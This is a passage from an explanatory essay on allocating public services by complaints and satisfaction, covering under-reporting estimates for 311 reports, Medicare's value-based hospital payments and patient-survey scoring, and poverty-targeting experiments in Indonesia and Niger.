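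This is difficult because a neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few callers. In *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (2024), Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg used repeat reports of the same incident to distinguish between the two. They studied reports to New York City's parks department about hazards such as fallen trees, made through 311, the city's counterpart to 12345.

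Suppose that once a tree has fallen, people nearby report it at random moments, at an average rate of λ reports a day. The average wait for the first report is 1/λ days. The city cannot observe this wait because it does not know when the tree fell. But after the first report, it can count the further reports that come in at the same rate until an inspector arrives. Dividing the number of these repeat reports by the total number of days that reported trees spent waiting for an inspector gives an estimate of λ, and therefore of the average wait for the first report.

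Suppose two imaginary neighbourhoods each have 200 reported trees that wait ten days for an inspector, or 2,000 tree-days per neighbourhood. The first produces 400 repeat reports, so the reporting rate λ is 0.2 a day and the average tree goes unreported for five days. The second produces 133, so λ is about 0.067 and the average delay is 15 days. If a hazard disappears for some other reason after ten days, the chance that nobody ever reports it is e^(−10λ), which is about 14 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 51 per cent in the second.

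The calculation has to leave out the first report of each tree. A city's records contain only incidents with at least one report, so counting the first would overstate the reporting rate in every neighbourhood, most of all where residents report least. In the example, counting it would change the estimated rates to 0.3 and 0.167, shrinking a threefold difference to less than twofold.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and more than 900,000 in Chicago. After accounting for the type and seriousness of the incident, they found that some neighbourhoods reported about three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster in places with higher incomes, more graduates, a larger share of white residents and a denser population. This comes much closer to systematic under-service than anything in the Beijing studies, because income and education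 are traits an observer could name in advance.

The method assumes that people are as likely to report a tree after someone else has reported it as before. Some people surely don't bother once they know a neighbour has called. This would make the estimated delays too long everywhere, but it would distort the comparison between neighbourhoods only if it were more common in some than in others.

Slow reporting matters more when a city measures its response time from the first call. If the city promises to inspect within ten days everywhere, the tree lies there for up to 15 days on average in the first imaginary neighbourhood and up to 25 in the second. Promises of 15 days and five days would make both totals 20. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) models how a city should set such promises, divide its inspectors among neighbourhoods and order their visits to incidents.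 Using New York data, Liu and Garg found that existing practice was both less efficient and less fair than it could be, and that a city would give up little efficiency by treating neighbourhoods more equally. That result came from a simulation, so it shows what the parks department could achieve with its existing capacity, not what it has achieved.

Repeat reports can help estimate under-reporting only for problems that several people could report, such as a fallen tree. If a pensioner is the only person who could report her damp bedroom and she does not call, there are no reports to estimate from, so someone has to inspect the home to find the problem. The town of Yongding, in the west of Beijing, checks its older housing estates before the rainy season, and the city says the town has repaired more than 700 leaks for 360 households this way.

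## US hospitals paid partly for patient satisfaction

US hospitals lose money when patient satisfaction is low, whereas officials in Beijing lose standing with their superiors. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, withholds 2 per cent of its basic payments to most general hospitals and redistributes the money according to a score, a quarter of which comes from a patient survey. MHA's *Medicare Quality Program Reference Guide* (2026) traces the scheme, called Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, to the Affordable Care Act of 2010. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has adjusted payments under the scheme since October 2012.

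The formula allocates money among hospitals. It does not determine which patients get a bed, an operation or a nurse's time, so it can affect patients only through what hospitals do to earn the money or can no longer afford after losing it. According to CMS's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program*, the aim is to reward hospitals for the quality of their care and not just the quantity.

HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) puts the pool of withheld payments at about $1.9 billion for the year that began in October 2026. CMS expects 51.7 per cent of the 2,448 hospitals to gain and the rest to lose. eCFR's *Process for reducing the base operating DRG payment amount* (2012) requires the total paid out to equal the total withheld, so if every hospital raised its score by the same proportion, no hospital would receive more money.

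### From survey answers to points

The survey is the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). Hospitals or their contractors send it to a random sample of adult patients after they go home. Most scored questions are about how often something happened, such as nurses listening carefully, with the answers never, sometimes, usually and always. Another is an overall rating from 0 to 10. Answers about events should depend less on a patient's expectations than answers to a plain question about satisfaction, which matters if satisfaction is experience minus expectation. The overall rating depends more on expectations than the answers about events do.

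HCAHPS Online's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) explains that a hospital's result on each topic is the percentage of patients who gave the most positive answer. An answer of "usually" therefore counts no more than "never". A manager who wants points has more reason to improve care for patients who are almost satisfied than for those the staff treated worst.

Six topics, which CMS calls dimensions, count for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CMS has suspended scoring of two others, staff responsiveness and the transition to care at home, because it changed the survey and must first publish a year of results from the new version. For those three years, hospitals earn nothing directly when staff come quickly to help a patient reach the bathroom. CMS will score responsiveness again in 2030, along with new measures of rest and care coordination.

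CMS also adjusts the percentages for the mix of patients, including their age, education, self-rated health, language and type of treatment. Suppose that in every hospital 84 per cent of patients in good health say nurses always communicated well, against 74 per cent of those in poor health, and that the country has equal numbers of each. A hospital where four-fifths of patients are in poor health would have a raw result of 76 per cent. Reweighting its answers to the national mix raises this to 79. The adjustment is fair if ill people rate the same communication more harshly, but if hospitals everywhere communicate worse with ill people, it removes a real difference in care from the results.

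### One hospital's payment

For each dimension CMS sets a threshold, which is the median hospital's result in an earlier year, and a benchmark, which is the average among the best tenth. A hospital at the benchmark gets 10 points. Between the two, it gets

9 × (result − threshold) / (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5,

rounded to a whole number. It can instead earn up to 9 points for improving on its own earlier result, and CMS counts whichever figure is higher.

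The table applies this to an imaginary hospital, using the real thresholds and benchmarks for fiscal 2027 from Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). The hospital has improved only on cleanliness and quiet, where its result rose from 56 to 60 per cent.

| Dimension | Threshold (%) | Benchmark (%) | Hospital's result (%) | Points |
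|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with nurses | 77.3 | 86.3 | 80 | 3 |
| Communication with doctors | 77.5 | 86.3 | 80 | 3 |
| Communication about medicines | 58.1 | 70.1 | 62 | 3 |
| Cleanliness and quiet | 63.4 | 77.7 | 60 | 1 (for improvement) |
| Discharge information | 86.0 | 91.5 | 88 | 4 |
| Overall rating | 68.8 | 84.0 | 74 | 4 |

The points total 18, which CMS multiplies by 8/6 to get 24 because two dimensions are missing. It then adds as many as 20 points for consistency, depending on the hospital's weakest dimension. This hospital's weakest is cleanliness and quiet, where its result of 60 lies 86 per cent of the way from the national floor of 38.4 to the threshold. It therefore gets 17 points for avoiding a very poor result, nearly as many as for everything it did above the median, and its survey score is 41 out of 100.

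The other three domains are clinical outcomes (mostly survival for 30 days after admission), safety (mostly infections) and Medicare's spending per patient. Each of the four domains counts for a quarter of the total. If the hospital scores 48, 35 and 20 on these three, its Total Performance Score is (41 + 48 + 35 + 20)/4 = 36.

CMS converts scores to payments by multiplying them all by the same number, the slope, which is set so that total payments equal the pool. A hospital therefore gets back 2 per cent of its basic Medicare payments, multiplied by its own score and divided by the average score, with larger hospitals counting for more in the average. If that average is 30, this hospital, with its score of 36, gets back 2 × 36/30 = 2.4 per cent. On basic Medicare payments of $40 million, it gives up $800,000 and receives $960,000, a gain of $160,000. With a score of 24, it would have lost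 $160,000.

The formula also determines how much a hospital earns for one kind of improvement relative to another. This hospital would earn about $80,000 by moving from the threshold to the benchmark on communication with nurses, which means nine more patients in every hundred answering "always". It would earn about $100,000 by making the same move on heart failure, which means raising those patients' 30-day survival rate from 88.8 to 91.3 per cent. These amounts result from the equal weights and from how far the best hospitals are above the median on each measure. A regulator who directly weighed better communication against saving lives would probably choose different amounts.

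CMS has changed the weights before. In the first year, the survey made up 30 per cent of a hospital's score and adherence to recommended treatment made up the other 70 per cent. Survival and spending did not count. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2017 that some hospitals with below-median quality scores received bonuses because they scored well on spending.

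### Satisfied patients and mortality

The best-known evidence against paying for satisfaction comes from patients' ratings of their doctors, not of hospital stays. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey that follows each household for two years. In it, 51,946 adults reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall. The researchers divided respondents into quarters by satisfaction in the first year and compared their use of care in the second. Death records for 36,428 of the respondents covered an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died.

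After Fenton and colleagues adjusted for income, insurance, health, earlier use of care and many other factors, the most satisfied quarter of patients had 8.8 per cent higher health spending than the least satisfied quarter, 9.1 per cent higher spending on prescription drugs and 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission. Their risk of death was 26 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 53 per cent). The researchers suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments of little value, some of which do harm.

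Two of the study's findings weigh against the obvious objection that very ill people rate their doctors highly because they see more of them and grow to depend on them. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and leaving out people with poor health and several chronic diseases raised the excess risk of death to 44 per cent. But the two middle quarters had almost the same mortality as the least satisfied, and it should have been higher if the harm from pleasing patients rose steadily with satisfaction. Before adjustment, the most satisfied quarter spent only about 2 per cent more than the least satisfied, so most of the gap in spending depends on the statistical model.

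Ron Hays of UCLA also objected that the estimated effect was implausibly large, because it made a good experience with doctors more dangerous than a major chronic disease. He added that only 21 per cent of the deaths in the data came from causes that health care could have prevented. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015), a reanalysis Hays worked on, separated these deaths from the rest. Satisfaction predicted the deaths that care could not have prevented, but had no significant association with those it could. More than half of respondents had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so one early rating is weak evidence of the care people received before they died.

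This is fairly strong evidence that something other than bad care produced at least part of the link. Doctors may spend longer with patients who are dying, and the question about time spent was the only individual question that predicted mortality. The lack of a link with preventable deaths is weaker evidence, because there were only about 270 such deaths (21 per cent of the total), too few to rule out a moderate effect.

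Several of the original researchers studied the question again with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which followed 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within the two years of the survey. Adjusting only for social and demographic traits, they found no link between satisfaction and death. When they added self-rated health and related measures, the most satisfied quarter had 57 per cent higher odds of dying than the least satisfied, and this time the risk rose with each quarter. After further adjustment for smoking, chronic diseases and use of care, the figure was 59 per cent. The pattern appeared only in women, which the researchers had not predicted.

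Jerant and colleagues took this as an answer to the criticism that they had adjusted too little for illness, since more adjustment did not weaken the link. But a link that appears only after adjustment for self-rated health could come from temperament. If cheerful people overrate both their health and their doctors, among people who rate their health the same, the most satisfied will tend to be sicker than they say. Adjusting for the number of diseases and prescriptions should have corrected some of this bias but did not, so temperament may not be the whole explanation. The studies give no good estimate of how many people, if any, die because their doctors tried to please them.

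### Hospitals with better ratings

The evidence is more favourable when it compares hospitals, as Medicare's formula does. *Patients' Perception of Hospital Care in the United States* (Jha, Orav and colleagues, 2008) compared early HCAHPS results with how often hospitals gave recommended treatments. Hospitals in the top quarter for patient ratings gave heart-attack patients the recommended treatments 95.8 per cent of the time, against 93.1 per cent in the bottom quarter. Hospitals with more nurses per patient also had better ratings.

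Glickman and colleagues (2010) looked beyond treatment records to survival, studying 6,467 heart-attack patients at 25 hospitals. Fewer patients died in hospital where patients were more satisfied, even after the researchers accounted for how closely each hospital followed treatment guidelines. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies from many settings and found that better patient experience was generally associated with safer and more effective care.

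Both sets of findings could be true. A well-staffed hospital may earn high ratings and keep more patients alive, while the patients who rate their doctors highest include some who got a scan or a drug they did not need. The comparison between hospitals is the relevant one for deciding which hospitals deserve money, and it suggests that patient ratings partly reflect quality. However, the difference Jha and colleagues found was small, and both their data and Glickman's predate the payments. Ratings that went with good nursing when little money depended on them may be a less reliable sign of it once managers have a budget for raising them.

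### The pain questions

Until 2018 the survey asked patients how often staff controlled their pain well and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. The answers helped determine hospitals' payments. Many doctors feared that this would push hospitals to prescribe opioids, which were then causing a national epidemic of addiction and overdose. On KevinMD (2012), a blog for physicians, one writer warned that good care sometimes means refusing patients habit-forming pain medication, and quoted a colleague's complaint that people falsely equated "giving people what they want" with good medicine.

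The fear had some basis. Jerant and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that patients are less satisfied when doctors refuse their requests, along with evidence that doctors give in to requests to protect their ratings. But there is little direct evidence that the hospital survey had this effect. Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) found slightly more new opioid prescriptions after discharge from hospitals with better pain ratings, among Medicare patients who had not recently taken opioids. Lee and colleagues (2017) found no correlation between the amount of opioids that 47 Michigan hospitals prescribed after surgery and the hospitals' pain ratings. Both studies compared hospitals, so neither could show whether individual doctors prescribed opioids to avoid bad reviews. National opioid prescribing peaked in 2012, the year the payments began, and then fell, which makes a large effect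 unlikely.

CMS said it knew of no study showing that the pain questions had increased prescribing, but it removed the pain dimension from the payment formula from fiscal 2018 to end any perceived pressure to prescribe. For patients discharged from January 2018, it replaced the questions with new ones about whether staff had talked with them about their pain and how to treat it. The SUPPORT Act of 2018, a law on the opioid crisis, then restricted pain questions in the survey, and CMS dropped the new ones from October 2019.

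Pain relief is one of the things people most need from a hospital, but the survey no longer includes direct questions about it. A hospital that leaves surgical patients in severe pain can lose points only if they score it lower on other questions, most likely the overall rating. Removing the pain questions eliminated a possible reason to overprescribe, but also a direct financial reason to notice patients with untreated pain.

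### Hospitals that serve poor patients

Chatterjee, Joynt and colleagues (2012) found that 63.9 per cent of patients at safety-net hospitals, which treat large numbers of poor patients, gave an overall rating of 9 or 10, compared with 69.5 per cent at other hospitals. Safety-net hospitals also had much lower odds of meeting the standards that would earn them money.

Harsher judgment by patients does not seem likely to explain why hospitals that serve less educated people get lower ratings. In the survey that Fenton and colleagues used, people with low incomes and people with less education were more likely to be highly satisfied with their doctors, other things being equal. If hospital patients answer in the same way, the adjustment for education lowers these hospitals' scores. Their lower ratings may well reflect noisier wards and fewer nurses, which are real shortcomings but cost money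 to fix.

Gilman and colleagues (2015) found that 63 per cent of safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, lost money under the programme in fiscal 2014, against 51 per cent of other hospitals. Safety-net hospitals did worse on the patient survey and on adherence to recommended treatment, but about the same on survival, with an average score of 32 against 31. They would therefore have lost less money if the formula had given more weight to survival and less to the survey. The sums are small, since no hospital can lose more than 2 per cent of its basic payments and most lose far less. Neither study measured whether the lost money led to worse care.

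In 2023, CMS tried to correct for this by adopting a health equity adjustment that would begin in fiscal 2026. It would have given up to 10 bonus points to hospitals that performed well and treated many patients poor enough to qualify for Medicaid as well as Medicare. Mediocre hospitals would have gained little, even if many of their patients were poor. CMS abolished the adjustment in its final rule for fiscal 2026, as the American Hospital Association reported, and the rule for 2027 does not restore it.

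### Whether the payments improved care

The programme has produced little measurable improvement. Figueroa and colleagues (2016) compared deaths within 30 days at 2,919 participating hospitals and 1,348 exempt ones, most of them small rural hospitals, and found no sign that the programme had reduced mortality. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2017) matched participating hospitals with similar exempt ones and found no extra improvement in patient experience or in adherence to recommended treatment. Deaths among pneumonia patients fell more in the participating hospitals, but deaths among heart attack and heart failure patients did not.

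Patient ratings did rise over the period, but Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017) found that most of the rise came before the payments started, when CMS was already publishing each hospital's results, and that exempt hospitals improved too. Small rural hospitals are an imperfect comparison for large urban ones, and all three studies cover early years, when the score was weighted differently from today. Still, the two studies that measured patient experience agree, and one would most expect hospitals to respond on that part of the score. The incentive may be too weak. If three more patients in every hundred said that nurses always communicated well, the imaginary hospital would earn about $27,000, which is not enough to pay for one nurse.

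The survey also goes only to patients who were admitted and left the hospital alive, so someone who gives up after a long wait in the emergency department never receives it. According to HFMA, CMS asked in 2026 for comments on measuring access to emergency rooms and the speed of care there, for possible use in the payment formula. CMS has not yet added such a measure.

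## Cash transfers in Indonesia: satisfaction tested against measured poverty

Unlike Medicare, researchers in Indonesia could survey families who received nothing as well as those who received help, and they had measured the families' poverty before anyone chose the recipients. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of deciding who gets a cash payment. Residents were far more satisfied with one method than with the others, so the experiment comes close to a direct test of whether a popular allocation leaves more need unmet. It falls short because none of the methods was designed to maximise satisfaction.

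The Indonesian government had reason to care about both the accuracy and the popularity of its targeting. In 2005 and 2008, its Direct Cash Assistance programme paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households. The World Bank estimated that in the first round 45 per cent of the money went to households that were not poor, while 47 per cent of the poor got nothing. Residents protested about the lists of recipients, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

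The researchers and the national statistics bureau then ran a small programme in 640 villages across three provinces, covering one neighbourhood in each, with 54 households on average. Recipients got a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a labourer's daily wage. The researchers randomly assigned each village to one of the three methods and fixed the number of payments in advance, so the method did not affect how many households were paid. A separate survey firm had already recorded the consumption of more than 5,700 households without mentioning the programme. The researchers counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for purchasing power.

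### How each method chose the recipients

An ordinary means test checks a family's income, which is difficult where most people work informally and have no payslips. A proxy means test instead predicts consumption from things a visitor can see or easily ask about. Statisticians start with an existing survey that recorded both consumption and these traits for a sample of households. In the usual version they fit the equation

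ln c = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e,

where c is consumption per person, each x is a trait such as brick walls or a motorbike, and e is the part of consumption that the traits do not explain. They choose the weights b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Enumerators then record the traits of every household in the programme area, and the equation turns them into a predicted level of consumption, which is the household's score.

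Suppose the formula for one district starts at 5.6, adds 0.20 for brick walls and 0.25 for a motorbike, and subtracts 0.15 for each child. A family with brick walls, a motorbike and two children scores 5.75, a predicted consumption of about 314,000 rupiah per person a month. A family with bamboo walls, no motorbike and one child scores 5.45, or about 233,000 rupiah, so it has the better claim to a payment. The first family's score would still be 5.75 if its only earner had fallen ill last month and its consumption had dropped to 200,000 rupiah per person.

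The formulas used 49 indicators, including roof type, appliances, schooling and occupation, with separate weights for each district. On average, they explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

In the second group of villages, residents ranked one another. A facilitator went door to door to invite people to a meeting, and 45 per cent of households came. After a discussion of what distinguishes poor families from richer ones, the facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best-off. He drew two cards with households' names on them, asked which household was better off and attached both to the string. He then added the other cards one at a time, in random order, until every household was ranked. The meetings took an hour and 40 minutes on average. Nobody present knew how many payments there would be, so they could not tell where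 the cut-off would fall.

The mixed method began with the same kind of meeting. Enumerators then visited the households ranked poorest, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and the formula determined which of them would be paid. Villagers knew about this check in advance.

Counting the time villagers gave up, the ranking cost about $110 a village, the proxy means test $153 and the mixture $213.

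### Accuracy and satisfaction under each method

In this table, each figure for the ranking and the mixture is the average in the proxy means test villages plus the estimated difference.

| Outcome | Proxy means test | Villagers' ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out (%) | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Very poor households left out (%) | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| Other poor households left out (%) | 55 | 60 | 58 |
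| Middle-income households included (%) | 23 | 30 | 28 |
| Rich households included (%) | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Complaints in the village's comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Residents who said the list left out a poor household (%) | 57 | 38 | 59 |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate (%) | 57 | 94 | 76 |

Judged by measured consumption, the villagers' ranking made three more errors per hundred households than the proxy means test, an only marginally significant difference. Most of the extra errors were near the poverty line, where villagers gave money to households just above it instead of households just below. They identified the very poor about as often as the test did. A lottery for the same number of payments would have made about 44 errors per hundred households, so all three methods did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

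Most of the poor households that received no money were left out because of the ranking methods rather than the limited budget. About 35 per cent of the surveyed households were below the poverty line and 30 per cent received money, so a perfect ranking would have left out about one poor household in seven, while every method left out about half.

The choice of method would hardly affect the poverty rate. Alatas and colleagues simulated a programme that pays 100,000 rupiah a month, as Direct Cash Assistance did. The poverty rate fell from 33.9 per cent to 31.5 per cent with the formula and to 32.0 per cent with the villagers' ranking. The share who were very poor was slightly lower with the ranking (13.7 per cent) than with the formula (14.0 per cent), but either difference between the methods could be due to chance.

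The difference in satisfaction was much larger. Ranking meetings cut complaints by more than 60 per cent, and residents in those villages wanted fewer households added to the list or removed from it. Staff also had less trouble handing out the money. The mixture made as many errors as the ranking and, among ordinary residents, was no more popular than the formula.

Approval of the list itself, or of a local procedure, explains residents' satisfaction better than taking part in the meetings does, because satisfaction was just as high where only a handful of residents had attended. Residents may also have been reluctant to criticise a list their neighbours drew up.

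### Local leaders and tired villagers

The usual objection to letting a community choose is that its leaders will favour their friends and relatives. To test this, the researchers randomly restricted half of the meetings to at most seven people, invited by the neighbourhood head. Errors were no more common in these meetings than in the open ones. Across the ranking villages, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money than similar households were under the formula. Most of this gap disappeared in the restricted meetings, but even there leaders' families were no more likely to receive money than under the formula.

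This is good evidence about a single $3 payment. Leaders had little to gain by cheating and no earlier round to learn from, and Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation might increase over time.

Fatigue probably caused some errors. Villagers considered the households in random order, so the researchers could compare early decisions with late ones. The last household was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misplaced than the first, although chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine. The villagers were slightly more accurate than the formula at the start of a meeting and clearly less accurate by the end. Shorter meetings might therefore bring the villagers' overall accuracy closer to the formula's.

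### What villagers meant by poor

If consumption is the right measure of need, residents preferred a method that was slightly worse at finding the poor. But the villagers may have been using a better measure of need than consumption, in which case some of their apparent errors were correct choices. To test this, Alatas and colleagues used other measures from their survey before the programme. Residents had ranked a sample of their neighbours in confidence, the neighbourhood head had done the same, and each household had placed itself on a six-step ladder from the poorest people to the richest. The table gives the correlation between each of these measures and each method's ranking of households.

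| Measure of poverty | Proxy means test | Villagers' ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' confidential rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Household's own place on the ladder | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The high correlation with neighbours' rankings is unsurprising, since much the same people ranked one another twice. The last row is more informative because people placed themselves on the ladder before they knew of any payment, so they had no reason to exaggerate their poverty. The villagers' ranking matched their answers better than the formula did. This was not because people pleaded their own case at the meeting, since the match was about as good where no more than seven residents attended.

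Villagers also had information about consumption that the formula did not capture. Among households with the same proxy score, neighbours tended to rank those that consumed less as poorer. So a lack of information is unlikely to be the main reason their list differed from a ranking by consumption.

Some of the ways the meetings departed from ranking by consumption look like improvements. If two households have the same consumption per person, the larger one usually lives better, because its members share a roof, a stove and a cooking pot. The meetings ranked a household about 11 percentile points richer than a household half its size with the same consumption per person. They also ranked households as richer if they had relatives among the local leaders or kept their savings in a bank, both of which help a family through a bad year. They ranked ethnic minorities as slightly poorer than others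 with the same consumption, which is the opposite of what discrimination would produce.

The results for widows are harder to interpret. At the meetings, neighbours ranked widows' households 11 points poorer than others with the same consumption, perhaps because a widow has less capacity to earn. Yet widows placed themselves only about one point lower on the ladder than other people did, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Either the neighbours overestimated widows' hardship or the widows had learned to expect little, as Sen suspected of the widows in the Calcutta health survey. The ladder cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures felt need, which depends on what people expect.

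The villagers' public meetings made no measurable allowance for households with a disabled member, even though both neighbours and the households themselves rated such households in the confidential survey as poorer than their consumption implied. The formula's lists did place them about 8 points lower. If this happened in round after round, the meetings, which were the more popular method, would systematically under-serve these households.

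The self-assessments therefore favour the second reading, but only modestly. Villagers' judgments often differed from people's self-assessments (the correlation was 0.45), and the self-assessments had a correlation of only 0.26 with consumption. Alatas and colleagues concluded that the formula's small advantage did not justify overruling the villagers. That seems right for this programme, in which the very poor did equally well either way, but the argument would be weaker if the popular method had missed more of them.

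### The dispute over proxy means tests

The formula's failure to reach about half of Indonesia's poor is typical of proxy means tests. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) tested several versions on data from nine African countries. The standard version helped to filter out people who were not poor but excluded many who were, which reduced its effect on poverty. One reason is that a least-squares formula pulls predictions towards the average, so the poorest households look better off than they are. In their tests, methods that focus on the poor generally did better, such as quantile regression, which can fit the lower part of the distribution instead of its average.

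Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017), in *Exclusion by design*, go further and say the test can reasonably be described as a lottery. The exclusion errors they collected from programmes around the world range from about 50 per cent in Georgia to 93 per cent among the poorest twentieth of households in an Indonesian scheme. Most formulas in developing countries explain between 40 and 60 per cent of the variation in consumption. Even on the survey data used to build the formula, a test meant to select the poorest tenth of households typically misses about 60 per cent of them, and one meant to select the poorest fifth misses about half.

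More errors arise because enumerators take short cuts, some respondents lie, and governments often wait five years or more between surveys while families' circumstances change. A family's assets can also reflect income it no longer has. In Zambia, Kidd and colleagues met a couple in their eighties who were caring for a disabled son of about 60 and had almost no income. The programme had rejected them, almost certainly because they still lived in the solid house they had built when they could work. Such a family has little chance of winning an appeal, because the enumerator recorded its house correctly and the fault is in the formula.

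These are serious failings, but most of the tests do better than the comparison with a lottery suggests. A lottery that pays a tenth of households misses 90 per cent of the poorest tenth, not 60 per cent. The comparison is more accurate for the Indonesian scheme and for a programme in northern Kenya. In Indonesia, a lottery with places for a twentieth of households would have missed 95 per cent of the poorest twentieth. The Kenyan programme missed 62 per cent of the poorest 26 per cent of households, and a lottery with enough places for that group would have missed 74 per cent.

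Raw exclusion figures also overstate the formula's errors, because they include poor households left out for lack of places. Kidd and colleagues calculate that a test which selects a fifth of Rwandan households would exclude 63 per cent of the poorest two-fifths. A perfect test with the same number of places would still exclude 50 per cent of them, so the formula is responsible for 13 percentage points.

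Premand and Schnitzer (2018) similarly defend targeting in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, arguing that comparisons of error rates between countries can mislead because the rates depend on how many people are poor and how many a programme can pay. They also use simulations by Brown and colleagues to compare a well-calibrated test with spreading the same budget over everyone. If a fifth of the population is poor and the budget can cover a fifth of the population, the test reduces the number of poor people by 23 per cent and the universal payment by 14.5 per cent. The calculation assumes perfect information and no transaction costs, which favours the test.

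Kidd and colleagues reject the fixed budget. They argue for pensions, child benefits and other payments to whole age groups, which need no poverty score but would require higher taxes. These schemes can reach more of the poor because they cover more people overall. The dispute is therefore partly about public spending, and both sides have a stake in it. Premand and Schnitzer work for the World Bank, which promotes proxy means tests, while Kidd and his colleagues work for a consultancy that has advised governments to adopt payments to whole age groups.

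Critics and supporters of proxy means testing both cite the Indonesian experiment. Kidd and colleagues treat it as proof that the test is inaccurate even in a well-funded pilot, because it missed about half of its target group. PIDE's *Food Subsidies Programs In Pakistan* cites it to support the view that proxy means testing is among the best ways to reduce errors. Both uses are defensible, because the test made slightly fewer errors than the alternatives despite missing so many poor people.

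Governments still use the method despite criticism. Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024) reports that more than 50 countries now have social registries, which rank households for several programmes at once, and that most use proxy means tests. A family with one wrong score can then miss out on several kinds of help. Researchers have also used these scores to evaluate newer methods. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* simulated ways of finding the poorest 29 per cent of people in Togo. It checked the results against measured consumption in one dataset, but a 2020 phone survey had not asked about consumption, so there it used a proxy means test as the benchmark. If that test wrongly classed a family as well-off and the new method also rejected the family, the rejection would count as correct.

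### Later trials in Indonesia and Niger

In a second Indonesian trial, in 600 villages, some people had to apply for the transfer. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (almost the same title as the earlier study), found that this self-targeting selected poorer recipients than a proxy means test and cost less to administer. This supports allocating by expressed need, which works badly on a complaints hotline if people in trouble do not call. A cash payment gives poor people a clear reason to apply, and the inconvenience of applying may put off those who need the money less.

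Premand and Schnitzer compared accuracy with popularity in Niger, where much more money was at stake. The government was introducing a cash programme paying about $20 a month for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of 318 villages one of three methods for choosing recipients: a proxy means test, a formula for predicting food shortages, or selection by villagers. Where villagers chose, each village formed three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and a mixed one of other residents. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the rankings.

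The proxy means test was better at finding people with low consumption. Its recipients consumed 15 per cent less per person than those the committees chose, and 93 per cent of them were below the national poverty line, compared with 85 per cent of the committees' recipients. Since 85 per cent of the households the committees passed over were also poor, the committees did no better than random selection at identifying people below the line. But they did choose households with fewer possessions, less livestock and less stored food. The test matched neighbours' opinions of who was poor about as well as the committees did, whereas in Indonesia it had done much worse.

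| People asked in Niger | Average satisfaction (1 to 4) | Wanted the same method again (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 3.7 | 94 |
| Non-recipients | 2.9 | 71 |

Whether people received money affected their satisfaction far more than how the programme chose recipients. Recipients were about equally happy with every method, but non-recipients were 7 points more likely to want the proxy means test again than to want the committees again, and 11 points more likely to want the food formula again than the committees. *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2021), the published version of the study, therefore describes the formulas as more legitimate to non-recipients.

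Those non-recipients did not think the proxy means test was more accurate. They were 12 points more likely than non-recipients in committee villages to say that someone who was not poor had been paid. Nearly half of all respondents thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, a risk the formula avoids, and they had reason to think so. Members of the mixed committee were 20 points more likely to be on its list than equally poor households, and leaders were 14 points more likely to be on theirs. Averaging the three lists reduced the advantage to 8 points.

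The committees also tended to overlook households that few neighbours knew, but averaging the lists corrected this. The proxy means test was somewhat more likely than the committees to wrongly exclude households that had suffered droughts, illness or other shocks, as one would expect of a score based on possessions that change slowly.

An agency that chose its method by satisfaction would therefore have picked the villagers' ranking in Indonesia and a formula in Niger. Premand and Schnitzer suggest that differences in poverty, inequality and trust between neighbours may explain the contrast. The size of the payments may also matter, because people have more reason to manipulate a list when each recipient gets $480 than when each gets $3.

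The choice of measure mattered as much in Niger as in Indonesia. Schnitzer (2016), in *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems?*, found little overlap between the households selected there by a proxy means test and by a method that aid agencies use in food crises. The proxy means test was better at finding people who are poor all year, while the agencies' method was better at finding those who run short of food in the lean season.

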